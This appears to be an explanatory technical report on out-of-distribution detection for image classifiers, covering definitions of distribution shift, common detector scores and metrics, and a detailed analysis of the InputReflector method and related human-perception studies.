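# In-distribution, deviated and out-of-distribution inputs to neural networks, and why they are hard to tell apart

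## The three kinds of input and how detectors are measured

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to give every new input one label from a fixed list. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that the classifier's training hasn't prepared it to label, so that a system can refuse them or hand them to a person. Inputs can differ from the training examples in more than one way, and the right response depends on how they differ.

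A digit classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, might receive three different images after deployment. The first is a clean 7, much like the 7s in the training set, and the system should answer "7". The second is a 7 from a badly focused camera. It looks unlike the training images but is still a 7, so the system should read it as one, either directly or after correcting the image. The third is a picture of a shirt. None of the ten digits is the right answer, so the system should give no answer. The classifier cannot do that on its own, because it has ten outputs, one per digit, and always returns the digit with the largest output. *Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) draws the same distinction with similar examples (a normal digit, a blurry or bright one, and a non-digit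 image) and calls the middle kind "deviated".

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

X denotes an input image and Y its correct label. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, or how common each possible image is, and P(Y|X) is the rule that assigns a label to each image.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In both cases, the correct labelling rule, the one a careful human labeller would apply, stays the same. The network has only learned an approximation of that rule, which may well fail on cartoons or night images, and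 this is why covariate shift matters in practice.

Semantic shift occurs when inputs come from classes that were absent from training. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives an image of a fox. Researchers agree more on the example than on the notation. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X). Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, define it as a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels, that introduces new classes. Hodge and colleagues also count cases where an existing label changes its meaning. The simplest test is whether the input's correct label is on the classifier's list. A change in P(Y) alone does not amount to semantic shift. If the postcodes on a stack of envelopes contain twice the usual number of 7s, P(Y) is unusual, but a digit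 classifier can still read every digit.

The two shifts can occur separately or together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as two independent axes. For a driving system, a bicycle may be a new category, familiar categories at night are a change of conditions, and a bicycle at night would be both. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) formalizes the separation by assuming that every image x arises from a semantic feature s and a covariate feature c, and that the label depends only on s, so y = g(s). Blurring an image of a 7 changes c, while replacing the 7 with a shirt changes s. The same paper notes that the division depends on the labels in use, since snow and beaches are backgrounds in most image collections but classes in ImageNet-21K, a very large one.

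### What "out-of-distribution" means

The field calls both shifts "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Tamang and colleagues write of "OOD with covariate shift" and "OOD with semantic shift", and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also puts both under one heading. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, uses the term more narrowly and treats a blurry dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still on the list of classes. Its formal definition is hard to reconcile with this. It calls a distribution out-of-distribution if nearly all of its probability falls where the training distribution has almost none, and blurry dogs would qualify whenever the training photographs are all sharp.

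*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), reports that most work looks for new classes, but that some researchers also want to flag covariate shift because it often lowers accuracy. The survey also gives a definition that depends on the application, in which the inputs to catch are those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For example, an ordinary photo classifier should cope with blur, but the operators of a medical classifier may prefer that it refuse any scan that departs at all from the training conditions.

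In this report, an in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data. A deviated input has changed in appearance, but its correct label is unchanged and is one of the model's labels. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that none of the model's labels correctly describes. "Shifted" covers both deviated and OOD inputs.

### Three places to draw the line

The dispute over words reflects a practical choice about which inputs a detector should reject.

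A detector can judge inputs by appearance and reject those that are improbable under P(X), but there is no natural threshold for how improbable is too improbable. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate this by brightening photographs step by step, where no particular step takes the image out of the distribution. They argue that, strictly, only the training images are in-distribution beyond doubt. Researchers get round this by counting a dataset's own test images as in-distribution.

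Drawing the line by class means rejecting an input only if its correct label is not on the network's list of classes. This task is called new-class detection, and a detector built for it should accept deviated inputs. The right answer is usually clear. For example, a dinosaur is not one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a common set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. But it is hard to say whether a badly corrupted picture of a dog is still a dog, a question raised by Guérin and colleagues. An image of a 7 that is blurred enough becomes a grey smudge that nobody could call a 7, so a deviated input can gradually become an OOD one even when the line is drawn by class.

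The remaining option ignores where the input came from and asks whether the model gets it right. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model f as

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where Ω(x) is the true answer for x. Failure detection is the task of rejecting everything outside this set. The definition leaves no fuzzy cases as long as somebody knows the true answer, but it ties the line to one particular model, and retraining the model moves it. A shirt always falls outside the scope of a digit classifier, because no digit it returns can be correct.

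Five images show how far the three lines differ.

| Image | Classifier's answer | By appearance | By class | By correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 7 | 7 | accept | accept | accept |
| Clean 7 in an awkward hand | 1 | accept | accept | reject |
| Blurred 7 | 7 | reject | accept | accept |
| Blurred 7 | 1 | reject | accept | reject |
| Shirt | 8 | reject | reject | reject |

Only the clean, correctly read 7 and the shirt get the same verdict in every column. A detector that rejects a blurred 7 the classifier read correctly discards a good answer, and one that accepts the awkward 7 lets an error through. An error can get through even when the input looks ordinary. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. The sign belongs to the domain the system should handle, but the model may still fail to learn it.

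### How a detector works

Nearly all detectors compute a score S(x) for each input and compare it with a threshold τ. If high scores mean "normal", the detector accepts x when S(x) is above τ and rejects it otherwise. Many scores can be computed from a trained classifier without retraining it. Developers usually set the threshold on in-distribution data, for instance at the value that 95% of held-out digits exceed, because they have plenty of digits but no representative sample of everything that is not a digit. InputReflector, the tool that Xiao and colleagues built, applies two thresholds to one distance to sort inputs into three groups instead of two.

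The scores come mostly from three sources, and the simplest is the classifier's own confidence. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities that add up to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the largest of these probabilities as a score. This is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

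$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Suppose a clean 7 produces a logit of 6 for "7", 3 for "1" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. The exponentials are about 403.4, 20.1 and eight 1s, which add up to 431.5, so the MSP is 403.4/431.5, or 0.93. A blurred 7 might produce 3 for "7", 2 for "1" and 0 for the rest. Its MSP is 20.1/35.5, or 0.57. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector accepts the clean digit and rejects the blurred one.

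MSP has a blind spot, because adding the same amount to every logit, or subtracting it, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Let the shirt produce the logits of the clean 7 with 4 taken off each: 2, −1 and eight times −4. Every class now has weaker support, yet the MSP is still 0.93, and the detector accepts the shirt while it rejects the blurred 7. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the lost information. In its simplest form the energy of an input is

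$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

and low energy means "normal", so detectors use −E(x) as the score. It comes to 6.07 for the clean 7, 3.57 for the blurred 7 and 2.07 for the shirt, and a threshold of 3 accepts both 7s and rejects the shirt. Liu and colleagues also show how the two scores relate: the logarithm of the MSP equals E(x) plus the largest logit. In-distribution inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two terms pull against each other and MSP loses part of the signal.

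These logits are invented to show the mechanism. Energy also has weaknesses. *TriScore* (2026) points out that a trained classifier may tend to give some classes larger logits regardless of the image. To correct for this, TriScore subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

A different source of scores is distance. Inside the network, just before the logits, each image has a representation as a vector, its embedding. If the embeddings of training 7s form a cluster, then an image far from that cluster and from the other nine is suspect. The best-known score of this sort, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cluster relative to how widely the cluster spreads in that direction. For an embedding z and a class with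 mean μ_k, the squared distance is

$$d_k(z) = (z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_k)$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a record of the spread. The detector takes the distance to the closest class. If the training embeddings have a variance of 4 along some direction, a displacement of 2 counts as 2²/4 = 1. Along a direction with a variance of 0.25, the same displacement counts as 16. The method gives each class its own mean but one shared covariance matrix, and *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains why: a single class usually has too few examples for a reliable matrix of its own. A simpler relative, the nearest-neighbour score, skips the clusters and measures the distance to the closest training embeddings.

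Density scores don't use the classifier. A developer trains a second model to estimate P(X) and flags the inputs to which it assigns a low probability. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) notes that this works without labels. This approach matches the definition of P(X) most directly, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) warned in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that such models can rate unrelated images as more probable than familiar ones.

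The score is a single number, whatever its source, and blur and a change of subject can both lower it. An operator can tell from a low score that something about the image is unusual, but not what.

### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 990 of every 1,000 inputs are digits, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time but misses all 10 inputs that aren't digits. Researchers mostly report two other figures.

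AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the score correctly ranks a random input from the group to keep against a random input from the group to reject. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose four clean digits, which should be kept, score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four shirts, which should be rejected, score 0.92, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. The two highest digits score higher than all four shirts, the digit at 0.90 scores higher than three, and the digit at 0.60 scores higher than two. The ranking is therefore right in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 81%.

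AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system has to use one. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of the inputs it should keep. It measures the share of the other inputs that also get through, so lower is better. For example, if a detector should keep 100 digits and reject 50 shirts, the threshold is set so that 95 digits pass. If 20 shirts also pass, FPR95 is 40%. Liu and colleagues use this convention, but in OpenOOD v1.5 Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of inputs the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. This switch can change FPR95 a great deal but doesn't affect AUROC.

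Both figures also depend on where we draw the boundary between the groups. For instance, we can add two blurred 7s to the example, with scores of 0.80 and 0.45. In new-class detection they belong with the clean digits, and the score orders 17 of 24 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 71%. If we divide inputs by appearance instead, the blurred 7s belong with the shirts, and the same detector with the same scores orders 20 of 24 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 83%. Zhang and colleagues use the name "full-spectrum" detection for tests that put deviated inputs in the group to keep, whereas standard tests leave them out.

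### Near and far

OOD inputs also differ in how much they resemble the training data. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, calls a dataset near-OOD if it has new classes in a similar style, and far-OOD if the style is obviously different too. The terms describe a relation between two datasets. FashionMNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, is near-OOD for a classifier trained on MNIST digits because its images have the same plain background, so the shirt is near-OOD if it comes from FashionMNIST. The benchmark lists FashionMNIST as far-OOD for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs.

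The grouping can also be based on difficulty. ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs, has a thousand classes so varied that Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to sort other datasets by meaning, and instead grouped them by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Near" then means little more than "difficult". When the grouping does follow style, the far datasets are a less informative test of new-class detection, because they change both the class and the style. Suppose a detector for the digit classifier rejects colour photographs of streets. It may be responding to the absence of a digit, or only to the absence of a plain background, in which case it would also reject a 7 on a street sign.

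## InputReflector: one learned distance with two thresholds

An ordinary detector may give a blurred 7 and a shirt equally low scores, and with a single threshold it can only reject both. Xiao and colleagues built InputReflector to treat them differently. It passes in-distribution inputs to the classifier, tries to repair deviated ones, and raises an alarm about OOD inputs so that a person can step in. To separate the three, it uses two thresholds on an input's distance from the training data. In-distribution inputs should fall below the lower threshold, deviated inputs between the two, and OOD inputs above the upper one.

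The scheme needs a distance that is smallest for in-distribution inputs, larger for deviated inputs and largest for out-of-distribution inputs. Pixel-by-pixel differences are unsuitable because shifting a 7 slightly to one side changes many pixels without changing the digit. InputReflector therefore learns its distance from examples.

### Training the distance

A Siamese network processes several images separately, with the same weights for each, and turns every image into an embedding. Early versions compared handwritten signatures. Training adjusts the weights until the distance between two embeddings is small for images that should count as similar and large for the others. InputReflector's network starts with the layers that the classifier itself uses to extract features from an image, and adds a few more on top. The distance between two images a and b is

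$$f(a,b)=\lVert e(a)-e(b)\rVert^2$$

where e(a) and e(b) are their embeddings.

The network trains on three sets of images: the original training set, a blurred copy of it and an extremely blurred copy. The blurred images stand for deviated inputs and the extremely blurred ones for OOD inputs. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to minimise, compares images of one class at a time. Let x_i and x_j be two clean 7s, x′ a blurred 7 and x″ a 7 blurred into a smudge. Then

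$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & \max(f(x_i,x_j)-f(x_i,x')+m_1,\ 0) \\ & + \max(f(x_i,x')-f(x_i,x_j)-m_2,\ 0) \\ & + \max(f(x_i,x_j)-f(x_i,x'')+m_2,\ 0)\end{aligned}$$

The margins m₁ and m₂ are fixed numbers, with m₁ smaller than m₂. Each line is zero when its condition holds and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. If d is the distance between the two clean 7s, the top line is zero when the blurred 7 is at least d + m₁ from x_i. The middle line is zero when the blurred 7 is at most d + m₂ from x_i, and the bottom line is zero when the smudge is at least d + m₂ from x_i. The loss therefore reserves distances between d + m₁ and d + m₂ for deviated images.

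Suppose that d = 1, m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 3, so that the band runs from 2 to 4. With the blurred 7 at a distance of 2.5 and the smudge at 5, the loss is

$$\max(1-2.5+1,0)+\max(2.5-1-3,0)+\max(1-5+3,0)=0$$

and these images give the network nothing to correct. If the smudge lies at 3.2 instead, the bottom line becomes max(1 − 3.2 + 3, 0) = 0.8, and so does the whole loss. The order is already right, since the smudge is further away than the blurred 7, but the smudge sits inside the band reserved for deviated images. Training then pushes the smudge outwards, or draws the two clean 7s closer together, until the loss disappears.

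Every image in this formula belongs to the same class, so the formula doesn't determine where the network should place a shirt, or how far apart it should keep a clean 7 and a clean 1. The only OOD examples are pictures of familiar things ruined by blur. The network inherits the classifier's feature layers, which already respond to differences between classes, but whether a shirt ends up beyond the upper threshold depends on how those layers happen to represent it.

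### The two thresholds and the repair

After training, Xiao and colleagues measure how far each validation image (an image held back from training) lies from its closest training image. They choose the two thresholds, K_in and K_out, from these distances. For a new input x, InputReflector computes the distance to the closest training image x_t,

$$D(x)=\min_{t} f(x,x_t)$$

and applies the rule

$$\begin{cases} D(x) < K_{in} & \text{in-distribution} \\ D(x) > K_{out} & \text{out-of-distribution} \\ \text{otherwise} & \text{deviated} \end{cases}$$

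InputReflector is a nearest-neighbour score with a specially trained embedding and a second threshold. Suppose the thresholds K_in and K_out are 1.5 and 4. A clean 7 at distance 0.8 goes to the classifier, a blurred 7 at 2.6 goes to the repair step, and a shirt at 6 triggers the alarm.

Mistakes at the upper threshold are not equally serious. If the blurred 7 has a distance of 4.3, the system unnecessarily sends a person an image it could have handled. But it would treat the shirt as repairable at a distance of 3.5 and return a digit.

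The repair step, called reflection, uses another auxiliary network, whose embedding places images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. InputReflector looks up the training image closest to the deviated input and returns that image's label, without altering the input itself. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier reads a brightened 7 as a 1, but the closest training image is a 7, so InputReflector returns "7". Detection and repair need separate embeddings because detection has to keep a blurred 7 apart from the clean 7s, while repair has to place it near them.

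### Results

The authors tested InputReflector on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using three classifiers with 9 to 20 layers (ConvNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-20) for each dataset. They distorted the test images by changing the blur, brightness, contrast or zoom. For each image, they searched for the distortion strength at which the classifier began to get it wrong, and used the image at that strength as the deviated input.

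Some of the OOD inputs were images from another dataset: clothing for the digit classifier, digits for the clothing classifier, and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The rest were test images distorted until neither classifiers nor people could recognise them.

InputReflector separated deviated from in-distribution images with a mean AUROC of 91.84%, against 75.01% for Generalized ODIN, a detector based on the classifier's confidence. Its mean AUROC for separating OOD images from the other two groups was lower, at 80.52%, against 71.02% for Generalized ODIN. With its thresholds applied, InputReflector recognised 77.19% of the deviated inputs.

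Despite the 91.84% average, InputReflector would have to flag about 43% of ordinary images (about 77% on CIFAR-10) to catch 95% of the deviated ones. Flagging an ordinary image does little harm in this system, though, because the repair step uses the label of its closest training image, which is often correct.

On a mixture of clean and deviated test images, the whole system gave the right label 84.63% of the time. The classifiers alone were right 50.08% of the time, but that figure is low by construction, since about half the images were selected because the classifier had mislabelled them. Data augmentation is a fairer comparison. Retraining the classifier with the blurred images added to its training set raised accuracy to 84.02%. The difference between the two methods was not significant, and InputReflector took longer (2.86 seconds against 0.98).

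Unlike an augmented classifier, which must give every input a label, InputReflector can raise an alarm. It also leaves the original classifier unchanged, which helps when some of the extra training data is harmful. One experiment tested this with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to fool a classifier. Retraining ResNet-20 on these and the blurred images lowered its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs from 81.62% to 75.38%. With the same extra data, InputReflector reached 82.96%.

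Averaged over all datasets and classifiers, the AUROC for OOD inputs was lowest in the blur tests, at 75.3%, compared with 80.0% for contrast, 82.6% for brightness and 84.2% for zoom. This is surprising because blur was the only distortion for which the network was trained on both moderate and extreme examples, so the upper threshold should have worked best there. One possible reason is the training itself. The loss pushes blurred images away from the clean ones, and may push them towards the region where unrelated images land. A brightened image that the network does not push outwards stays among the clean images, where this test counts it as correctly placed. If this explanation is right, a gain at the lower threshold can cause a loss at the upper one, since both use the same distance.

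### From blur to other distortions

InputReflector learned its distance from blur alone, so the other distortions test whether a detector built for one kind of deviation works on others. *Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) extends the work with two more distortions, rotation and shear (which slants the image). Adding them lowered the mean AUROC to 87.33% for deviated inputs and 78.49% for OOD inputs, and the share of deviated inputs recognised to 75.53%. Accuracy on the larger test was 80.09%, compared with 79.71% for augmentation.

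The table gives the AUROC for separating deviated from in-distribution images, averaged over the three classifiers. The last column shows Generalized ODIN on CIFAR-10 for comparison.

| Distortion | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (used in training) | 99.8 | 96.7 | 88.4 | 75.0 |
| Contrast | 98.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Brightness | 99.0 | 96.5 | 76.8 | 73.5 |
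| Zoom | 98.5 | 90.0 | 75.6 | 61.7 |
| Shear | 91.6 | 80.7 | 72.2 | 69.5 |
| Rotation | 84.3 | 78.4 | 62.6 | 63.0 |

On MNIST, what the network learns from blur transfers almost perfectly to contrast, brightness and zoom, and every classifier scores at least 97% on all three. Rotation is harder, and the score drops to 70.2% with VGG-16. A rotated digit is still a sharp white stroke on a black background, so it lacks the changes in grey values that the network would have learned to detect from blur. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC is about 12 points lower for brightness than for blur, and about 26 points lower for rotation. InputReflector does no better than Generalized ODIN on rotation.

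Poor transfer may be only part of the explanation. Each image was distorted only until the classifier failed, so the strength of the distortion varies between rows and between columns. If a CIFAR-10 classifier fails after slight brightening, its deviated images hardly differ from ordinary ones, and any detector would struggle with them. Deviated images are easy to spot when they come from testing a digit classifier that withstands heavy distortion.

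The results for ConvNet on CIFAR-10 help to separate the two explanations, because both detectors were tested on the same images. InputReflector scored 90.6% on blur, about the same as Generalized ODIN's 90.3%, but it did worse on brightness (75.2% against 88.9%), contrast (75.9% against 93.4%) and zoom (73.5% against 80.3%). The brightened images were evidently different enough to detect, and InputReflector missed many of them. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ConvNet is too simple to produce informative embeddings for CIFAR-10. That doesn't fit the result for blur, where InputReflector did better with ConvNet than with either of the larger networks. Its embedding was informative about blur, but much less so about the other distortions.

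When Xiao and colleagues trained InputReflector on blur and zoom together in 2022, the addition of zoom improved accuracy on zoom but not on the other distortions. They reported an accuracy 2.48% higher than with blur alone, but averaging their tables gives a smaller gain, from 80.1% to 80.6%. All of that gain comes from zoom, where accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.4%. On the four distortions still absent from training, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 76.0%. A broader set of distortions might do better, but this experiment gives no sign that the network was learning what distortions have in common.

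### What the test groups contained

These results also depend on what the authors counted as deviated and as OOD. In the experiments, an input counts as deviated only if it meets the usual definition and the classifier gets it wrong. A slightly blurred 7 that the classifier still classifies correctly belongs to none of the three test groups, and the same image can be deviated for one classifier and not for another.

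The test for deviated inputs is therefore partly a test of failure detection. The classifier mislabels all the blurred 7s in the test and labels nearly all the clean ones correctly. A detector could score well by detecting either blur or errors, and the AUROC doesn't show which. The test leaves out blurred images that the classifier still labels correctly, which might be the most common kind of deviated input in a real system. InputReflector could probably handle them, because it may get the right label from either the classifier or the closest training image.

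The OOD group mixes images from another dataset with images distorted beyond recognition. Both fit the definition of an OOD input, but only the distorted images resemble the smudges that the network trained on. The reported AUROC covers both kinds. Xiao and colleagues remark that InputReflector performs similarly to Generalized ODIN on the other dataset but catches more of the extremely distorted images. Its lead at the upper threshold therefore seems to come more from distorted images than from images of new classes.

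In the extended version, the authors made the extreme images by taking the maximum strength of a distortion and adding the strength at which the classifier had failed. They also checked by eye that every deviated image was recognisable. This method makes sense for blur, where more is always worse, but it is odd for rotation, because a rotated picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. Rotating a digit can also make its original label wrong, since a 6 turned upside down is a recognisable 9.

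The authors ran into such a case on FashionMNIST with VGG-16, where InputReflector had a mean AUROC of 67.86% for OOD inputs, below the 72.02% of Generalized ODIN. They explain that some clothes, such as trousers, look like the digit 1 after a change of contrast. For a clothing classifier, the altered trousers are a deviated input to repair, while a real 1 from MNIST is an OOD input to refuse. If the two pictures look alike, no threshold on a distance between pictures can separate them.

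### Where people stop recognising an image

InputReflector's upper threshold should ideally lie at the point where distortion destroys the meaning of an image. Several groups have looked for that point by showing distorted images to people.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, recruited about 2,000 people online. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds and had to decide whether it contained a car. The researchers applied eight distortions across their full range and collected five answers for every image. They measured the visual change on a scale from 0 to 1 as

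$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

where VIF, visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives. (They set Δ_v to 0 for changes that people can't see or that improve the image.) For each distortion they then found the value of Δ_v at which people's accuracy first dropped significantly.

That value varied widely. For ImageNet photographs, it was 0.48 for colour jitter (random changes of colour), 0.77 for contrast, 0.84 for artificial frost, 0.91 for random noise and 0.98 for defocus blur. It also depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny and already look blurry, it was 0.61 for frost and 0.60 for JPEG compression, compared with 0.84 and 0.94 on ImageNet.

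These numbers don't carry over directly to InputReflector, because its distance is not Δ_v. But learning the upper threshold from blur may be a problem, since people tolerated blur better than the other distortions. If the learned distance roughly follows visual change, a threshold that suits blur will be too high for changes of colour or contrast, and unrecognisable images will go to the repair step. A single threshold would work for all distortions only if the distance measured how much meaning an image had lost, and the training loss contains no information about when people stop recognising images.

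Hu and colleagues also set an easy task. A person can often tell that a blurred shape is a car without being able to say which kind, and ImageNet has separate classes for several kinds of car. Hu and colleagues' value also marks where recognition starts to get worse, which may be well before it fails.

The distance between those two points can be large. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), people sorted images into 16 categories under 65 conditions, each combining one type of distortion with one strength. Their accuracy was indistinguishable from that on undistorted images in only 7 conditions, but significantly better than guessing in 54. In most conditions, people did worse than usual but still recognised some of the images. Each condition had four participants, so the exact counts should be treated with some caution, but the broad middle range is hard to dismiss. An image in that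 range may be a deviated input for one viewer and an OOD input for another.

InputReflector's tests leave out most of this range. The deviated images come from the point where a classifier first fails, and the extreme ones from a point beyond the maximum strength. A deployed system would also receive the images in between, and would probably separate them less well than the 80.52% suggests.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) covered the whole range more evenly in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They collected about 70,000 answers on distorted images from 7,718 people, again with 16 categories and 200 milliseconds per image, and plotted accuracy against Δ_v for 14 distortions. None of the neural networks they tested matched people across the whole range. People can still recognize some images that the classifier cannot, which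 leaves room for a repair step.

The same study found that people were about equally robust to similar distortions, such as different types of random noise, whereas networks reacted to them differently. If a detector uses a network's internal features, as InputReflector does, learning to detect one type of noise may therefore not help it detect another.

Software testers who generate test images automatically also need to know which of the images still mean anything. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels in the classifier's domain. They had 220 people judge images from five generators, and compared these judgments with the results of two automatic validators. Each validator is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training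 images. It accepts an image if the reconstruction error is below a single threshold, so its decision depends on the image's appearance.

The validators agreed with people 78% of the time overall, but they failed badly in some cases. The generator DeepXplore alters the lighting of MNIST digits or covers parts of them with small patches. The two human judges agreed on 93 of these images, judging 75 valid and 18 invalid. SelfOracle, one of the validators, accepted only 15 of the 75 valid images but all 18 invalid ones. Riccio and Tonella attribute the rejections to the background, which is always black in MNIST but was not in many of the altered images. They also report that DeepXplore turned some digits almost entirely black or white. An autoencoder may reconstruct such an image easily because it contains so little detail, which would explain how a meaningless image could pass.

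On ImageNet, the validators accepted everything. Their training data contained so many textures and shapes that they could reconstruct almost any picture, including some that people described as showing no real object.

The two judges also disagreed with each other on the validity of about a quarter of the generated house numbers. Among the house numbers they considered valid, only 38% on average still showed the digit that the generator had started from. One generator, for example, turned a 5 into a convincing 1. Anyone who assumes that such an image kept its label will count a correct classification as an error. A check that an image is still recognisable, like the one in the InputReflector experiments, therefore has to include a check that people recognise the same thing in it as before.

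Some of the generated images do keep their label, but InputReflector's lower threshold cannot reliably separate them from ordinary inputs. DLFuzz adds faint noise to an image until the classifier makes a mistake. Riccio and Tonella's judges considered every DLFuzz digit they agreed on to be valid, and 99% of these still showed the original digit, which makes them deviated inputs. In a 2022 test by Xiao and colleagues, InputReflector distinguished DLFuzz digits from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 54.18%, which is close to guessing.

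They took the low figure as a sign that DLFuzz produces tests with too little variety. The figure also shows that InputReflector misses deviated inputs when the change is small, even if it makes the classifier fail every time. The repair step was more useful here than the detector, since InputReflector still gave the right label for 75.85% of these digits.

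## ImageNet-OOD: do detectors respond to a new class or a new style?

InputReflector uses two thresholds, on the assumption that a new style moves an input away from the training data and a new class moves it further. Xiao and colleagues trained their network to produce roughly that order. Most detectors get no such training, and their scores may fall more for a sketch of a familiar object than for a photograph of an unfamiliar one. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) ran an early experiment on this in *Generalized ODIN*, which also introduced the detector later used as the comparison for InputReflector.

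### Photographs, sketches and doodles

DomainNet contains images of 345 classes of object in several styles. Hsu and colleagues used four of the styles: photographs, sketches, infographics and quick drawings (rough doodles). They split the classes into group A, with 173, and group B, with 172, and trained a classifier only on photographs from group A. A photograph from group B shows a new class in the familiar style, a sketch from group A shows a familiar class in a new style, and a sketch from group B is new in both respects. They counted all of these as images to reject. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing them from photographs from group A.

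| Images to reject | What is new | MSP | Mahalanobis | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, B | class | 75.1 | 53.6 | 69.8 |
| Sketches, A | style | 75.5 | 59.5 | 84.5 |
| Sketches, B | both | 81.8 | 60.4 | 89.1 |
| Infographics, A | style | 79.6 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
| Infographics, B | both | 82.1 | 80.9 | 90.9 |
| Quick drawings, A | style | 78.8 | 67.4 | 96.9 |
| Quick drawings, B | both | 80.5 | 66.1 | 97.4 |

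New classes were the hardest to detect, then new styles, then both together. For MSP, the difference between a new class and a sketch was negligible (AUROC of 75.1 against 75.5). For Generalized ODIN, a newer detector, AUROC was almost 15 points higher on sketches than on new classes, and 27 points higher on quick drawings. Generalized ODIN scored 9 points higher than MSP on sketches and 18 points higher on quick drawings, but 5 points lower on new classes. For quick drawings, also changing the class raised Generalized ODIN's AUROC by only half a point.

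The design of Generalized ODIN helps to explain this. An ordinary softmax probability takes for granted that the input belongs to one of the known classes. Hsu and colleagues make that assumption explicit with a variable d_in, which means "this input comes from the training distribution", and write

$$p(y \mid d_{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{in} \mid x)}{p(d_{in} \mid x)}$$

Suppose a strange image has a 0.09 probability of both belonging to a given class and coming from the training distribution, and a 0.1 probability of coming from the training distribution at all. Both are low, as they should be, but the classifier reports their ratio, a confident 0.9. Generalized ODIN therefore gives the network two branches, h and g, computes each logit as h/g, and uses the largest h as its score. The branches h and g are meant to behave like the first and second probabilities, but training includes no outside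 examples that would force them to. The method also treats every image as either from the training distribution or not, so a sketch of a known class and a photograph of a new one both count as "not from the training distribution". By that standard, a high AUROC on sketches is a success, and it is a fault only if the system is supposed to accept sketches.

The DomainNet experiment does not control for the size of each change. It compares a large change of style, such as from photographs to doodles, with a change of class of unknown size, since some classes in group B may look much like classes in group A.

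### A test in which only the class changes

Most tests take the new classes from a different dataset, whose images usually differ in style too. For classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, common choices are iNaturalist, SUN and Textures, each of which covers one narrow domain. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) instead takes its new classes from ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet-21K, and the same procedure produced the images in both. Both take their class names from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree, with general concepts above specific ones.

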